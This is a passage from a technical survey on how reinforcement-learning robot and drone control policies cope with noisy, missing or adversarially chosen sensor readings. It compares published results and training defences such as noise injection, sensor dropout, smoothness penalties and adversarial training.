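That controller was at a disadvantage because it had trained with only light noise, so the researchers trained another version with the same noise as CAP and a network of comparable size. Under heavy corruption, the new version succeeded in 86.3% of runs on five types of terrain, versus 97.6% for CAP. But when they tuned its threshold for ignoring the camera, the best value was so high that it ignored the camera less than 1% of the time. The comparison is therefore mostly between two ways of using bad images, and is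 little evidence of how well switching works.

On the real robot, the researchers made five attempts on each of four courses.

| Camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 20/20 |
| Partly blocked | 5/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 19/20 |
| Fully covered | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/20 |

With its camera fully covered, the robot could still climb stairs because its joint and body sensors register each step on contact, and the next step is usually similar. Yu and colleagues' quadruped experiments also suggest that body signals are enough for ordinary walking. However, the robot can't feel a gap until a foot is already over the edge.

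The effect of losing a sensor also depends on when it happens. In one run on a mixed course, covering the robot's camera did no serious harm on the stairs, which it could climb without the camera, and the researchers removed the cover before the robot crossed a gap.

With only five attempts per course, a robot that succeeds 55% of the time would have about a 5% chance of five successes in a row. The difference between 19 and 20 successes could easily be luck, but the contrast between stairs and gaps is much clearer. The real-robot trials did not include the alternative controllers, so they don't show how much the image reconstruction contributed.

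Memory can mislead a robot when the camera is covered. In another demonstration, the robot reached the top of a staircase with its camera covered, then took one more high step on flat ground as if the stairs continued. A version trained without deliberate corruption of the camera summary took two such steps. The network's memory still represented the stairs, and no new image was available to correct it.

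### A drone that loses a camera in flight

A drone with a failed camera can turn to look with one that still works. Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, trained a drone policy with one to four depth cameras in random positions. A program combines their images into one view around the drone and adds a *validity mask* that marks which directions the cameras cover. An empty part of the view can mean either open space or no camera coverage, and the mask lets the policy distinguish the two.

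Rehberg and Alexis tested the policy in simulated rooms with 37 obstacles. In some tests, they turned off one camera mid-flight and updated the mask. The table compares these flights with flights where every camera worked. "Time-outs" are flights that neither crashed nor reached the goal. Their rate is calculated from the other two rates.

| | Two cameras | Three cameras | Four cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
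| Success, all working | 87% | 91% | 94% |
| Success, one lost in flight | 74% | 85% | 92% |
| Crashes, all working | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| Crashes, one lost in flight | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Time-outs, all working | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Time-outs, one lost in flight | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| Success with one camera fewer from the start | 78% | 87% | 91% |

Losing a camera in flight seems to do little more harm than starting without it. A drone that began with three cameras and lost one succeeded in 85% of flights, compared with 87% for a drone that had only two throughout. The gap was wider for drones left with one camera, 74% versus 78%, but with 1,000 flights behind each figure, it is barely larger than chance would explain.

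The loss gets smaller with more cameras partly because each camera covers less that the others miss. On average, one camera covers 12% of all directions, two cover 22% and four cover 38%. Adding a fifth, sixth or seventh camera raised coverage to as much as 55% but hardly changed the success rate.

With two cameras, time-outs rather than crashes accounted for more than half of the drop in successes, possibly because the drone flew more slowly or hesitantly. The reward during training encouraged the policy to fly towards directions its cameras could see. In a real corridor, a drone whose only camera faced away from the goal turned on the spot before moving forward. In another flight, the researchers switched to a camera facing the opposite way, and the drone stopped, turned about 180 degrees and continued. These individual demonstrations don't give a success rate for real flights.

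The mask marked all of these failures for the policy. The reported tests don't cover failures that the mask would miss, such as a camera freezing on an old image. The mask would still mark that camera as working, and the policy could fly the vehicle into an obstacle that the image didn't show.

Rehberg and Alexis examine cameras that point in a slightly different direction from the one the program assumes. This error is a constant bias because it shifts every obstacle seen by that camera. The tolerated errors, which they give as percentages of the ranges used in training, work out to about 9 degrees for a camera turned sideways and about 7 degrees for one tilted up or down. Horizontal errors of up to 4 cm in a camera's assumed position caused no loss in performance.

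### Noise that spoils the training signal

Noise can also make learning fail by corrupting the feedback used in training. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) study a simulated robot that moves around obstacles using lidar, which measures distances with light. The robot receives 64 distances from all around it, and its goal is given as the 64 distances recorded at the target.

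The method uses no external reward. If the robot ends up in the wrong place, the method treats that place as the goal and trains the policy to repeat the actions that led there. It also counts the attempt as evidence against using those actions to reach the original goal. It measures how badly the robot missed by learning which observations tend to occur close together in time.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise of 2.5%, 5% or 7.5% to every beam, during both training and testing. Over five training runs at each level, their method got gradually worse as the noise increased, and at 7.5% it learned very little. Two older methods improved slightly under mild noise but failed at higher levels.

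One of the older methods counts an attempt as successful if the list of 64 distances is within 0.1 of the goal's list. Noise of 0.025 per beam moves the list by about

$$0.025 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.2,$$

which is twice the limit, even if the robot is exactly at the goal. The share of training examples that earned a reward fell from about 0.64 to 0.03. With only four beams, the same noise would move the list by 0.05 and many successes would still count. The extra beams carry more information about the robot's position, but they make this particular measure of success much less reliable. A higher limit would accept more of the noisy successes, but it would also accept more attempts that ended in the wrong place.

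The new method doesn't use a fixed distance limit. Noise can shift individual readings considerably without changing which observations occurred close together, so the training signal degrades more slowly as noise increases. This helps under mild and moderate noise, but it doesn't give the policy a way to average successive readings.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues also replaced some of the robot's actions with random ones and found this more harmful than sensor noise "at matched levels". But the levels aren't equivalent, because 5% sensor noise is an error in each distance, while 5% action noise means one action in twenty is random. The result therefore doesn't show that robots generally tolerate bad sensors better than bad motors.

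### Comparing the results

The table puts the main results next to one from flow control. "Simulation" and "hardware" refer to where the researchers measured the loss.

| System | Corruption | Size | Change in performance | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and swimming tasks, Raffin and colleagues | One reading noisy or stuck | Several noise levels; stuck at 0 or 5 | SAC fell rapidly; fixed rhythm unchanged | Simulation |
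| Quadruped, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues | Missing or false depth points | Above 15% missing or 2% false | No drop in success | Simulation |
| Quadruped, same study | Upper front camera off | One of two front cameras | Little loss on most terrains; struggled on high obstacles | Simulation |
| Humanoid, *CAP* | Mixed corruption of depth images | Severity 7–9 out of 10 | Success 99.6% → 97.9% | Simulation |
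| Humanoid, same study | Camera partly blocked | Part of the image | 20/20 → 19/20 | Hardware |
| Humanoid, same study | Camera covered | Whole image | 20/20 → 5/20 | Hardware |
| Drone, Rehberg and Alexis | Camera lost in flight | One of two | Success 87% → 74% | Simulation |
| Drone, same study | Camera lost in flight | One of four | Success 94% → 92% | Simulation |
| Lidar robot, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues | Gaussian noise on all 64 beams | 2.5–7.5% | Gradual loss; little learning at 7.5% | Simulation |
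| Jets on a cylinder, Castellanos and colleagues | Gaussian noise on 22 velocity readings | 10% of incoming flow speed | Drag reduction 7.7% → 7.0% | Simulation |

These rows can't be ranked by how well each system tolerates bad sensors, because the effects are measured in different units and some researchers chose much harder tests than others. For example, covering the humanoid's camera on flat ground would probably have caused a far smaller loss than covering it before a gap.

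The policies were also trained differently. The humanoid, quadruped and lidar policies trained with corrupted readings, while the SAC policy that quickly lost performance had never encountered them. The drone policy trained with different numbers of cameras and received a signal when one failed.

The same drop in success rate is a larger relative increase in failures when failures were rare to begin with. The humanoid under mixed corruption and the drone with four cameras both lost about two percentage points of success, but the humanoid's failure rate rose about fivefold, from 0.4% to 2.1%, while the drone's rose by a third, from 6% to 8%.

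## Which changes to training make policies tolerate bad observations?

Engineers can add noise during training, switch sensors off at random, or penalise policies that react strongly to small changes in the readings. Each method has a drawback, and none works for every kind of error. Many of the robots that worked well with bad sensors had trained with bad sensors, but on the pole task, training with noise produced policies that could barely balance the pole.

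### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Noisy readings during training discourage a policy from reacting strongly to them. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return expected after action $a$ in state $s$, and suppose that it falls off around the best action like an upside-down bowl with curvature $M$. If the readings have errors with covariance $\Sigma$ and the policy has sensitivity matrix $J$, a second-order expansion gives

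$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, \pi(s+\varepsilon))\big] \;\approx\; Q(s,\pi(s)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(M\,J\Sigma J^{\mathsf T}\big).$$

The expansion also has a term that depends on the slope of $Q$, but that slope is close to zero near the best action. This leaves the return without the current error, minus a penalty on the action noise $J\Sigma J^{\mathsf T}$. The penalty is largest where a wrong action lowers the return most, and it quadruples when the noise's standard deviation doubles.

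The one-state loop used earlier shows the effect on a policy. Suppose a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 also hits the state at every step. With gain $k$ and sensor noise $\sigma$, the variance of the state is

$$V = \frac{1 + k^2\sigma^2}{1-(1.2-k)^2}.$$

The table gives the best gain for three levels of training noise and the variance when the resulting policy runs at each level.

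| Training noise | Best gain | Variance with exact readings | Variance at $\sigma = 1$ | Variance at $\sigma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.44 | 13.96 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.20 | 1.95 | 7.99 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.37 |

At every test noise level, the policy trained at that level performs best. The policy trained at $\sigma = 3$ corrects deviations too weakly when the sensors are better. With exact readings, the variance is almost twice the minimum, and at $\sigma = 1$ the policy does no better than the one trained without noise. Its low gain would also make it worse at handling a constant bias.

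### When training with noise fails

The calculation assumes that training finds the best gain, but noise makes that harder. Algorithms such as SAC train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return of each action. As with DDPG on the chaotic system, noise corrupts both the critic's input and its training target. Training then moves the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, which are often overestimates. Noise also makes it harder to tell which of two actions is better. If noise doubles the standard deviation of the return, detecting the same difference takes four times as many runs.

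Glossop and colleagues found in their pole experiments that training with observation noise can itself make a policy fail almost completely. They trained PPO and RAP, a method that trains against a population of adversaries, for a million steps at several noise levels, then tested each policy at several noise levels. Policies trained with noise got the near-zero scores already mentioned, while policies trained without it did better even in noisy tests.

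Glossop and colleagues suggest that the networks failed to learn the pole's behaviour and the noise at the same time. They tested longer training only with random forces on the pole, where policies trained with disturbances got worse between one and two million steps. Longer training might still have helped with observation noise. The reward may also have contributed to the failure. It is almost zero unless the pole is near its target, so if noise keeps the pole away from the target, the policy gets little information about how to improve.

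In another experiment, they improved tolerance without adding sensor noise by varying the pole's length and the masses of the pole and cart during PPO training. The resulting policy performed best overall across tests in which they changed the pole, pushed it or added observation noise. Under observation noise alone, a method that optimises the average of the worst returns did better. On a harder drone task, varying the physical parameters gave no clear advantage, but those tests didn't include observation noise.

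*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) studies the loss of *plasticity*, a network's ability to keep learning. The paper measures plasticity by moving the targets a random distance from the network's current outputs and calculating what fraction of the resulting error a fixed number of training steps can remove. If training removes 80% of the error, the network's plasticity is 0.8.

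Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated tasks, with the same noise level in every reading. Even mild noise greatly reduced returns on the two harder tasks, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. Noisier readings contain less information, so lower returns alone don't prove that learning failed. To test whether training contributed, they kept the noise the same and reset the policy and critic networks to new random weights every 200,000 steps. The resets improved scores across the three tasks combined, and their advantage over ordinary SAC grew with the noise. Part of the loss under ordinary training must therefore have come from poor learning.

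On the quadruped task, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 made the critic's estimates grow out of control, and ordinary SAC didn't recover. Most runs that did no better than random actions also had very low plasticity. On the humanoid task, the critic's estimates didn't diverge, and resets no longer helped much at the same noise level. The main effect of layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, was to prevent divergence. Combining it with resets worked less well than resets alone at all three levels of observation noise.

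In the easiest task, a running two-legged walker, networks trained with noise instead stayed more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suspect that noise kept them from settling too early on simple behaviour. Although noise preserved the networks' ability to learn, it did not improve final scores, which were slightly lower when plasticity was higher.

### When training with noise helps

Training with noise clearly helped in other experiments. In the walking tasks of Raffin and colleagues, it removed most of the performance loss caused by one corrupted sensor. The humanoid in *CAP* succeeded more often with badly corrupted images if it had trained on heavy corruption instead of milder noise. But in the study by Paris and colleagues, policies for the cylinder wake were slightly more robust when they trained without noise.

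These results may be compatible, but the explanation is an inference, because the experiments did not vary the relevant conditions one at a time. Training with noise seems to help most in these circumstances:

- The policy can do without the corrupted reading. Raffin and colleagues corrupted a single dispensable sensor, while Glossop and colleagues corrupted all four readings that describe the pole.
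- The policy has memory. The humanoid's network can combine successive images, whereas a memoryless policy can only react less strongly to each noisy reading.
- Part of the training signal is exact. The humanoid's network learned to reconstruct clean images, so it had a correct answer for every corrupted image. SAC's critic had to learn from noisy observations alone.
- The system doesn't already filter out the noise. The cylinder wake hardly responds to fast errors, so its controllers had little to gain.

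Starting with a policy that already balances the pole well and gradually raising the noise could test this. If the policy kept its score, the earlier failures probably came from the difficulty of learning from scratch under noise. Giving the critic exact readings while the policy receives noisy ones would show how much of the problem comes from the value estimates.

### Training with missing sensors

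Small random errors in every reading don't prepare a policy for losing a sensor completely. Suppose two sensors report the same signal $s$ and the correct action is $s$. A linear policy with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is perfect whenever the weights add up to 1, including when $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. That policy does nothing if the first sensor fails and returns zero. Now let each sensor fail independently with probability $p$ during training. The mean squared error is lowest when

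$$w_1 = w_2 = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, each weight is 0.526. The policy now uses both sensors, and about half of the action remains if either fails. When both sensors work, the action is 5% too large because the weights partly compensate for possible failures. A policy that also receives a signal marking each failure can avoid this error by using weights of 0.5 when both sensors work and a weight of 1 on the remaining sensor when one fails. It can learn this only if failures occur in training.

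Rahem and Suleiman (2025), in *Beyond Egocentric Limits*, tested this kind of training on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that crosses gaps, steps and hurdles. The robot has an onboard depth camera and also receives images from a remote camera, as if from a drone hovering overhead. The policy learns to copy a teacher that has exact terrain heights, and it receives a flag showing whether the remote camera is available. In some training runs, Rahem and Suleiman replaced the remote image with zeros for at least about two seconds at a time.

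The flag matters because the depth values run from −0.5 to 0.5. Without it, an image full of zeros would look like a flat surface halfway through the camera's range. The table gives the share of courses each policy completed.

| Policy | Remote camera on | Remote camera intermittent | Remote camera off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cameras, no dropouts in training | 90.2% | 28.2% | 23.2% |
| Both cameras, dropouts in training | 87.6% | 78.8% | 63.9% |

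A policy trained with only the onboard camera completed 61.0% of courses. A policy trained with both cameras and no dropouts did far worse than this when the remote camera was unavailable, apparently because it had learned to depend on the remote view. Another policy completed 91.8% of courses using only the remote camera, so a policy with both could do well in training without learning to use the onboard one. With dropouts in training, the policy had to learn to use the onboard camera too, and its performance without the remote camera rose to about the level of the policy trained with only the onboard camera.

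The change to training improved performance by about 50 percentage points with an intermittent camera and reduced it by 2.6 points with both cameras working, though some of the 2.6-point difference may be due to chance in training. As in the drone tests, a signal marked every failure, so the results don't cover unmarked failures such as a frozen image.

Rahem and Suleiman also trained policies with the remote camera displaced at random. A policy trained with the camera only in its ideal position succeeded in almost 90% of runs with the camera in that position, but in fewer than 30% when the camera could be up to 10 cm away. Training with displacements of up to 30 cm kept success above 80% in every test, including tests with displacements of up to 50 cm. Larger displacements in training slightly reduced the best performance.

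### Penalising abrupt actions

A penalty can reduce a policy's sensitivity without corrupting the readings it acts on. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* introduced a widely used version called CAPS, which is unrelated to the humanoid controller CAP. It adds two terms to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_T\, d\big(\pi(s_t), \pi(s_{t+1})\big) + \lambda_S\, d\big(\pi(s_t), \pi(\tilde s_t)\big), \qquad \tilde s_t \sim N(s_t, \sigma^2 I).$$

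Here $d$ is a distance between actions, and $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ are weights. The temporal term penalises changes between successive actions. The spatial term compares the action in the real state with the action in a slightly altered copy of that state. If $d$ is the squared distance, the spatial term averages about $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared sensitivities, much like the penalty from training with noise. But the altered state is used only to compute the loss, so the robot still acts on exact readings and the critic still learns from them.

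CAPS avoids much of the disruption that noise causes to learning, but its penalty is less selective. Training with noise penalises sensitivity most where a wrong action does the most harm, whereas CAPS applies the same weight everywhere. Its temporal term also penalises changes of action that the task requires.

### Networks with a built-in limit

A penalty lowers sensitivity on average but doesn't guarantee a limit. Barbara and colleagues instead build the limit into the network, so that its Lipschitz constant can't exceed a chosen value during or after training. On the pendulum task, an ordinary network averaged a reward of −153. A network with a limit of 4 did slightly worse, at −157, but was much more robust. When the readings arrived 0.1 seconds late, the ordinary policy couldn't hold the pendulum upright, but the limited one could. The limited policy also kept the pendulum upright under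 small adversarial perturbations, with only minor oscillations.

Barbara and colleagues tested random noise in Pong, where the policy receives images of the game, but not on the pendulum. They increased the noise until the policy lost on average. The ordinary network reached that point at a noise level of 18.7, and a network with a limit of 10 reached it at 35.0. Without noise, the limited network scored almost as high as the ordinary one (19.5, compared with 20.1).

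The way a network enforces the sensitivity limit strongly affects its score. The score of 19.5 came from "Sandwich" layers, which limit the sensitivity of the whole network without requiring every weight matrix to have a norm of 1 or less. Spectral normalisation, which gives each matrix a norm of 1, scored −19.4 with the same overall limit of 10, losing almost every point. Its actual sensitivity was far below the limit, and too low for a good policy.

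### Where smoothness hurts

Too low a limit harms any task that needs sharp switching. On the pendulum, performance fell when Barbara and colleagues reduced the limit from 4 to 3. The best policy switches the torque abruptly between −1 and 1. With a limit of $L$, this switch must spread over a distance of at least $2/L$ in the policy's inputs, which is 0.5 for a limit of 4 and 0.67 for a limit of 3. Within that band, the motor applies less than full torque, and even full torque is too weak to lift the pendulum directly.

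Limiting a policy's Lipschitz constant can also make stability impossible. The one-state loop needs a gain above 0.2, so no memoryless policy with a Lipschitz constant below 0.2 can stabilise it.

Wu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for policies that imitate an expert. If the expert switches sharply, a smooth policy can't copy it exactly. The worst-case loss is the copying error plus the loss from bad readings, and a lower limit reduces the loss from bad readings but increases the copying error. Their training method penalises the network only when its estimated limit exceeds a chosen value, so the penalty doesn't push the policy to be smoother than that value requires.

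A single limit for all states suits the pendulum poorly, because it needs a steep response only near its switching boundaries. Local penalties let the limit vary from state to state. One such method, L2C2, chooses the altered states $\tilde s_t$ based on how far the system moves in one step. It compares actions over a wide range of states when the system is moving fast and over a narrow range when it is nearly still. The altered states are still artificial, and the real system may never reach some of them.

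### Penalising what could not be predicted

*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* proposes a method called ASAP, which uses only states that occurred in training. An extra output of the network, $\pi_P$, learns to predict the next action from the previous state. The policy pays a penalty for departing from that prediction:

$$L_S = \big\|\pi(s_t) - \pi_P(s_{t-1})\big\|^2.$$

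A large change of action adds little to the penalty if it was predictable one step earlier, such as a leg pushing off at the usual point in each stride. A reaction to a random error in the latest reading adds to the penalty because it could not have been predicted.

ASAP also takes a temporal term from an earlier method, Grad-CAPS. If an action changes by $\delta_1$ in one step and by $\delta_2$ in the next, the penalty is

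$$L_T = \left(\frac{\delta_2 - \delta_1}{\tanh(\delta_1 + \delta_2) + \epsilon}\right)^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a single switch, such as 0, 0, 1, this equals about 1.7. For an action that jumps back and forth, such as 1, −1, 1, the two changes cancel in the denominator, which leaves only $\epsilon$, and the penalty is enormous. The term therefore allows a necessary switch but strongly discourages jitter.

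The table gives results for PPO on a simulated one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. A higher roughness score means more rapid variation in the actions.

| Training method | Hopper: return | Hopper: roughness | Walker: return | Walker: roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 2,902 | 1.71 | 2,654 | 1.76 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.28 | 2,179 | 0.57 |
| L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.34 | 2,014 | 1.69 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.19 | 1,967 | 0.34 |
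| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.18 | 3,128 | 0.35 |

ASAP reduced roughness by about 90% on the hopper and 80% on the walker. The differences in return are much less certain, because the returns have standard deviations of roughly 900 to 1,200. All four methods lowered the hopper's average return, and the researchers think ASAP smoothed the hopper's actions too much when they needed to change quickly.

Limiting the network's sensitivity did not reliably make the actions smoother. With SAC, LipsNet, a network that restricts local sensitivity, produced actions with a roughness of 0.84 on the hopper and 0.92 on the walker, compared with 0.86 and 0.82 for an ordinary network. Adding ASAP's penalties to LipsNet reduced its roughness to 0.38 and 0.49.

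Further experiments tested ASAP in a more realistic robot simulator, with observation noise and varied physical parameters. A robot arm's average distance from its target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. When the arm had to lift a cube, the average return hardly changed, but its standard deviation doubled, apparently because smoother actions limited exploration and some training runs learned poorly. These experiments show that ASAP produces smoother control, but they don't show how much sensor noise it can tolerate, because none of them compared performance at different noise levels.

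### Rewarding predictable behaviour

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole runs. Its method, MTC, rewards a policy for behaviour that is easy to compress. *Total correlation* is the amount of information saved by encoding all the steps of a run together instead of separately. A regular gait has a high total correlation because each stride largely predicts the next.

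The policy first converts each state $s_t$ into an internal summary $z_t$. Because total correlation is too hard to maximise directly, MTC adds a simpler bonus to the reward at each step:

$$\alpha \log \frac{q(z_{t+1} \mid \text{history})\; q(a_t \mid \text{history})}{f(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\; \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The two $q$ terms are learned predictions from earlier summaries and actions, $f$ is the network that produces the summary, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is high when what happens has a high probability under the predictions relative to its probability under the policy and $f$. Irregular reactions reduce the bonus, but a policy can still react to an unexpected event if the gain in reward is large enough.

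You et al. built MTC on SAC and trained 20 policies on each of eight simulated tasks. They then tested the policies, without further training, by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.1 to the observations. MTC had the best combined score under observation noise of the methods they compared.

Part of this lead may reflect better policies, because MTC also did better without noise. For example, it scored 933 against SAC's 683 on a task where a one-legged robot had to stand. Across the eight tasks with exact readings, SAC averages about 10% less than MTC when each task's scores are divided by the best method's score. The noise tests also compare each method with the best one on the task, so they don't measure how much of its noise-free performance each method keeps.

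These effects are easier to separate in two of the tasks. In a standing task for a two-legged walker, MTC and SAC scored almost the same without noise (983 and 985), but MTC did better with noise. Increasing the target for predictability on this task also improved noise tolerance without lowering the score on exact readings. In a running task, MTC scored higher than SAC without noise (874 and 811) but was comparable to it under observation noise, so MTC did not clearly improve noise tolerance there.

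A bonus for predictability is also unlikely to protect against a sensor with a constant bias. A constant error is easy to predict from the history, so a policy can react to it wrongly at every step and still earn the bonus.

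## How much worse is deliberate corruption than random noise?

Most of the experiments so far corrupted readings at random. A policy can pass such tests and still fail badly when someone chooses the errors, because a random error rarely points in the most harmful direction or arrives at the worst moment. This matters even for a machine that nobody will attack, because an ordinary fault can produce a harmful pattern by chance.

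### Choosing the direction of an error

Suppose a policy has one action and is nearly linear around the current readings, with sensitivities $J = (J_1, \dots, J_d)$ to its $d$ inputs. An error $e$ moves the action by $J \cdot e$. If the error has length $r$, it moves the action most when it points along $J$, by $r\|J\|$. If it points in a random direction, its components have an average square of $r^2/d$, so the typical movement is $r\|J\|/\sqrt{d}$. The worst-case error therefore moves the action $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as a typical random error of the same length, which is 10 times as far for 100 inputs and 3.9 times for 15.

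Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for classifiers. With $d$ inputs, a random error must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest chosen one to change a linear classifier's answer. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundaries between categories curve only slightly. Even partial control helps an adversary. With 10,000 inputs, a random error must be about 100 times as long as the shortest chosen one, but an adversary who can use only 100 random directions needs an error only 10 times as long as the shortest one.

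For a policy that averages redundant sensors, the worst case is an error that all of them share, which moves the action just as far with 15 sensors as with 100. The ratio is smaller with 15 sensors only because random errors do more harm, so it doesn't mean that a policy with fewer sensors is safer. A temperature change that shifts every sensor equally would produce this worst case without an adversary.

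The weights matter more. If each reading can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, chosen errors can move the averaging policy's action by at most $\varepsilon$, but they can move the action by as much as $100\varepsilon$ under the earlier policy with fifty weights of 1.01 and fifty of −0.99.

### Choosing the timing

In a feedback loop, an adversary can also make the errors of successive steps add up. In the one-state loop from earlier, with the gain of 0.367 that works best against white noise, errors of size $b$ and random sign give the state a standard deviation of $0.66b$. If the sign is always the same, the state settles $2.2b$ from its target, which is 3.3 times that standard deviation. For a policy with 100 inputs in the same loop, an adversary who chose both the direction and the timing of the errors would multiply their effect by 10 and by 3.3, making it 33 times that of random noise.

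The most harmful timing depends on the controller. With a gain of 2, the loop overshoots, so a deviation changes sign at every step and shrinks to 80% of its previous size. A constant error of size $b$ shifts the state by only $1.1b$, but an error of the same size that changes sign at every step causes an oscillation that grows to an amplitude of $10b$.

An adversary doesn't need to act at every step either. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that learn a model of their surroundings, cites earlier attacks that altered only selected frames and still degraded long-run behaviour. In de Priester and colleagues' obstacle task, for example, errors would matter most while the vehicle was near the centreline.

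### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define a model of this problem, the *state-adversarial MDP*. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of false observations that the adversary may show in state $s$. The adversary picks one of them, $\nu(s)$, and the policy draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$. The system still moves from the true state $s$. For a fixed policy, the expected return under the worst adversary satisfies

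$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The term $V(s')$ means that the adversary considers later steps too, and may accept a small loss now to cause a larger one later.

A POMDP can't represent the worst adversary, because its observation probabilities are fixed in advance and the worst adversary depends on the policy. False readings also differ from real changes in the surroundings. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, place objects such as onions on the counters of a simulated kitchen before a run begins. A policy may have to respond to these objects, whereas it should ignore a false reading. They found that existing defences against false readings may not suit real changes of this kind.

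In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any other from every starting state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that under a worst-case adversary there may be no such policy, deterministic or random. In their three-state example, the adversary shows the agent false states that make the normally optimal policy earn nothing. A policy that acts at random in every state still earns something, because false readings don't change how it acts.

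They then attacked PPO policies for simulated robots, changing each normalised reading by at most 0.05 or 0.075. The table gives average returns.

| Task | No errors | Random errors | Errors that change the action most | Most harmful errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 884 |

Random errors reduced the return by at most 8%, while the most harmful deliberate errors reduced it by about 80%. Errors chosen to change the walker's actions as much as possible barely reduced its return, so a large change in action isn't necessarily harmful. The errors that reduced its return to 914 came from an attack called Robust Sarsa, which learns to estimate the policy's future return and then searches for readings that make the policy choose actions with a low estimated return.

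### Too sensitive, or too little room for error

Later researchers attribute such failures to two weaknesses. A policy may react too strongly to small changes in the readings, or it may follow a plan that leaves no room for error (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*).

They illustrate the second weakness with a valley that has two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. In clear weather the short route is better, but in fog the wide bridge may be safer. Suppose the narrow bridge is 1 metre wide and the position reading can be wrong by 0.7 metres. Even a robot whose reading puts it in the middle may be over the edge, and smoother steering won't help. On a bridge 4 metres wide, the same error leaves plenty of room. To choose the wide bridge, the policy has to learn how errors affect the return over the whole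 crossing.

### Defences

Zhang, Chen and colleagues address the first weakness with a smoothness term that penalises the largest change in the action that any allowed error can cause at each state. CAPS, the smoothing method described earlier, instead compares the action at a state with the action at a randomly altered version of that state. With 100 inputs, a random alteration typically changes the action by only about a tenth as much as the worst alteration of the same size.

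A bound on the lost return motivates the penalty. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the worst error, meaning the largest difference in probability for any set of actions. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct the constant in the 2020 bound and show that the loss is at most

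$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}[D],$$

where the average is over the states that the policy visits without errors. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor is 20,000, but no policy can lose more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if $D$ averages less than 0.01. It gives a reason to reduce $D$, but is usually too loose to predict the loss.

Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds that combine the smoothness term with the objectives of two other defences. These bounds may explain why such combinations work well in practice. They also replace the fixed weight on the penalty with one that rises during training when worst-case performance is too low and falls when it is adequate.

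Certified bounds guarantee that each action stays within a calculated range. The calculation starts with the range of possible values for each reading and finds the range of possible outputs of each layer in turn. For example, if a neuron computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$ from two readings that can each be wrong by up to 0.1, the result can be wrong by at most 0.5. More refined methods, called convex relaxations, give narrower ranges by keeping track of how the neurons depend on the same readings. A certified bound applies to only one state, but it can be tighter there than a global Lipschitz limit. However, the guaranteed range can still include a harmful action. Other research, including *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), covers guarantees on performance itself.

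Training against an adversary can address both weaknesses, but early attempts often failed. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues attacked a humanoid policy during half of its training steps, it scored only 234 in tests without errors. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy learns nothing from an adversary so strong that the task becomes impossible, and little from one that is too weak.

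*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes training the adversary by reinforcement learning too. The method alternates between training the adversary to lower the return of a frozen policy and training the policy against a frozen adversary. The adversary can learn to plan ahead, so the policy has a reason to choose the wider bridge. But training both takes about twice as many simulation steps as training the policy alone.

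### Training without a separate adversary

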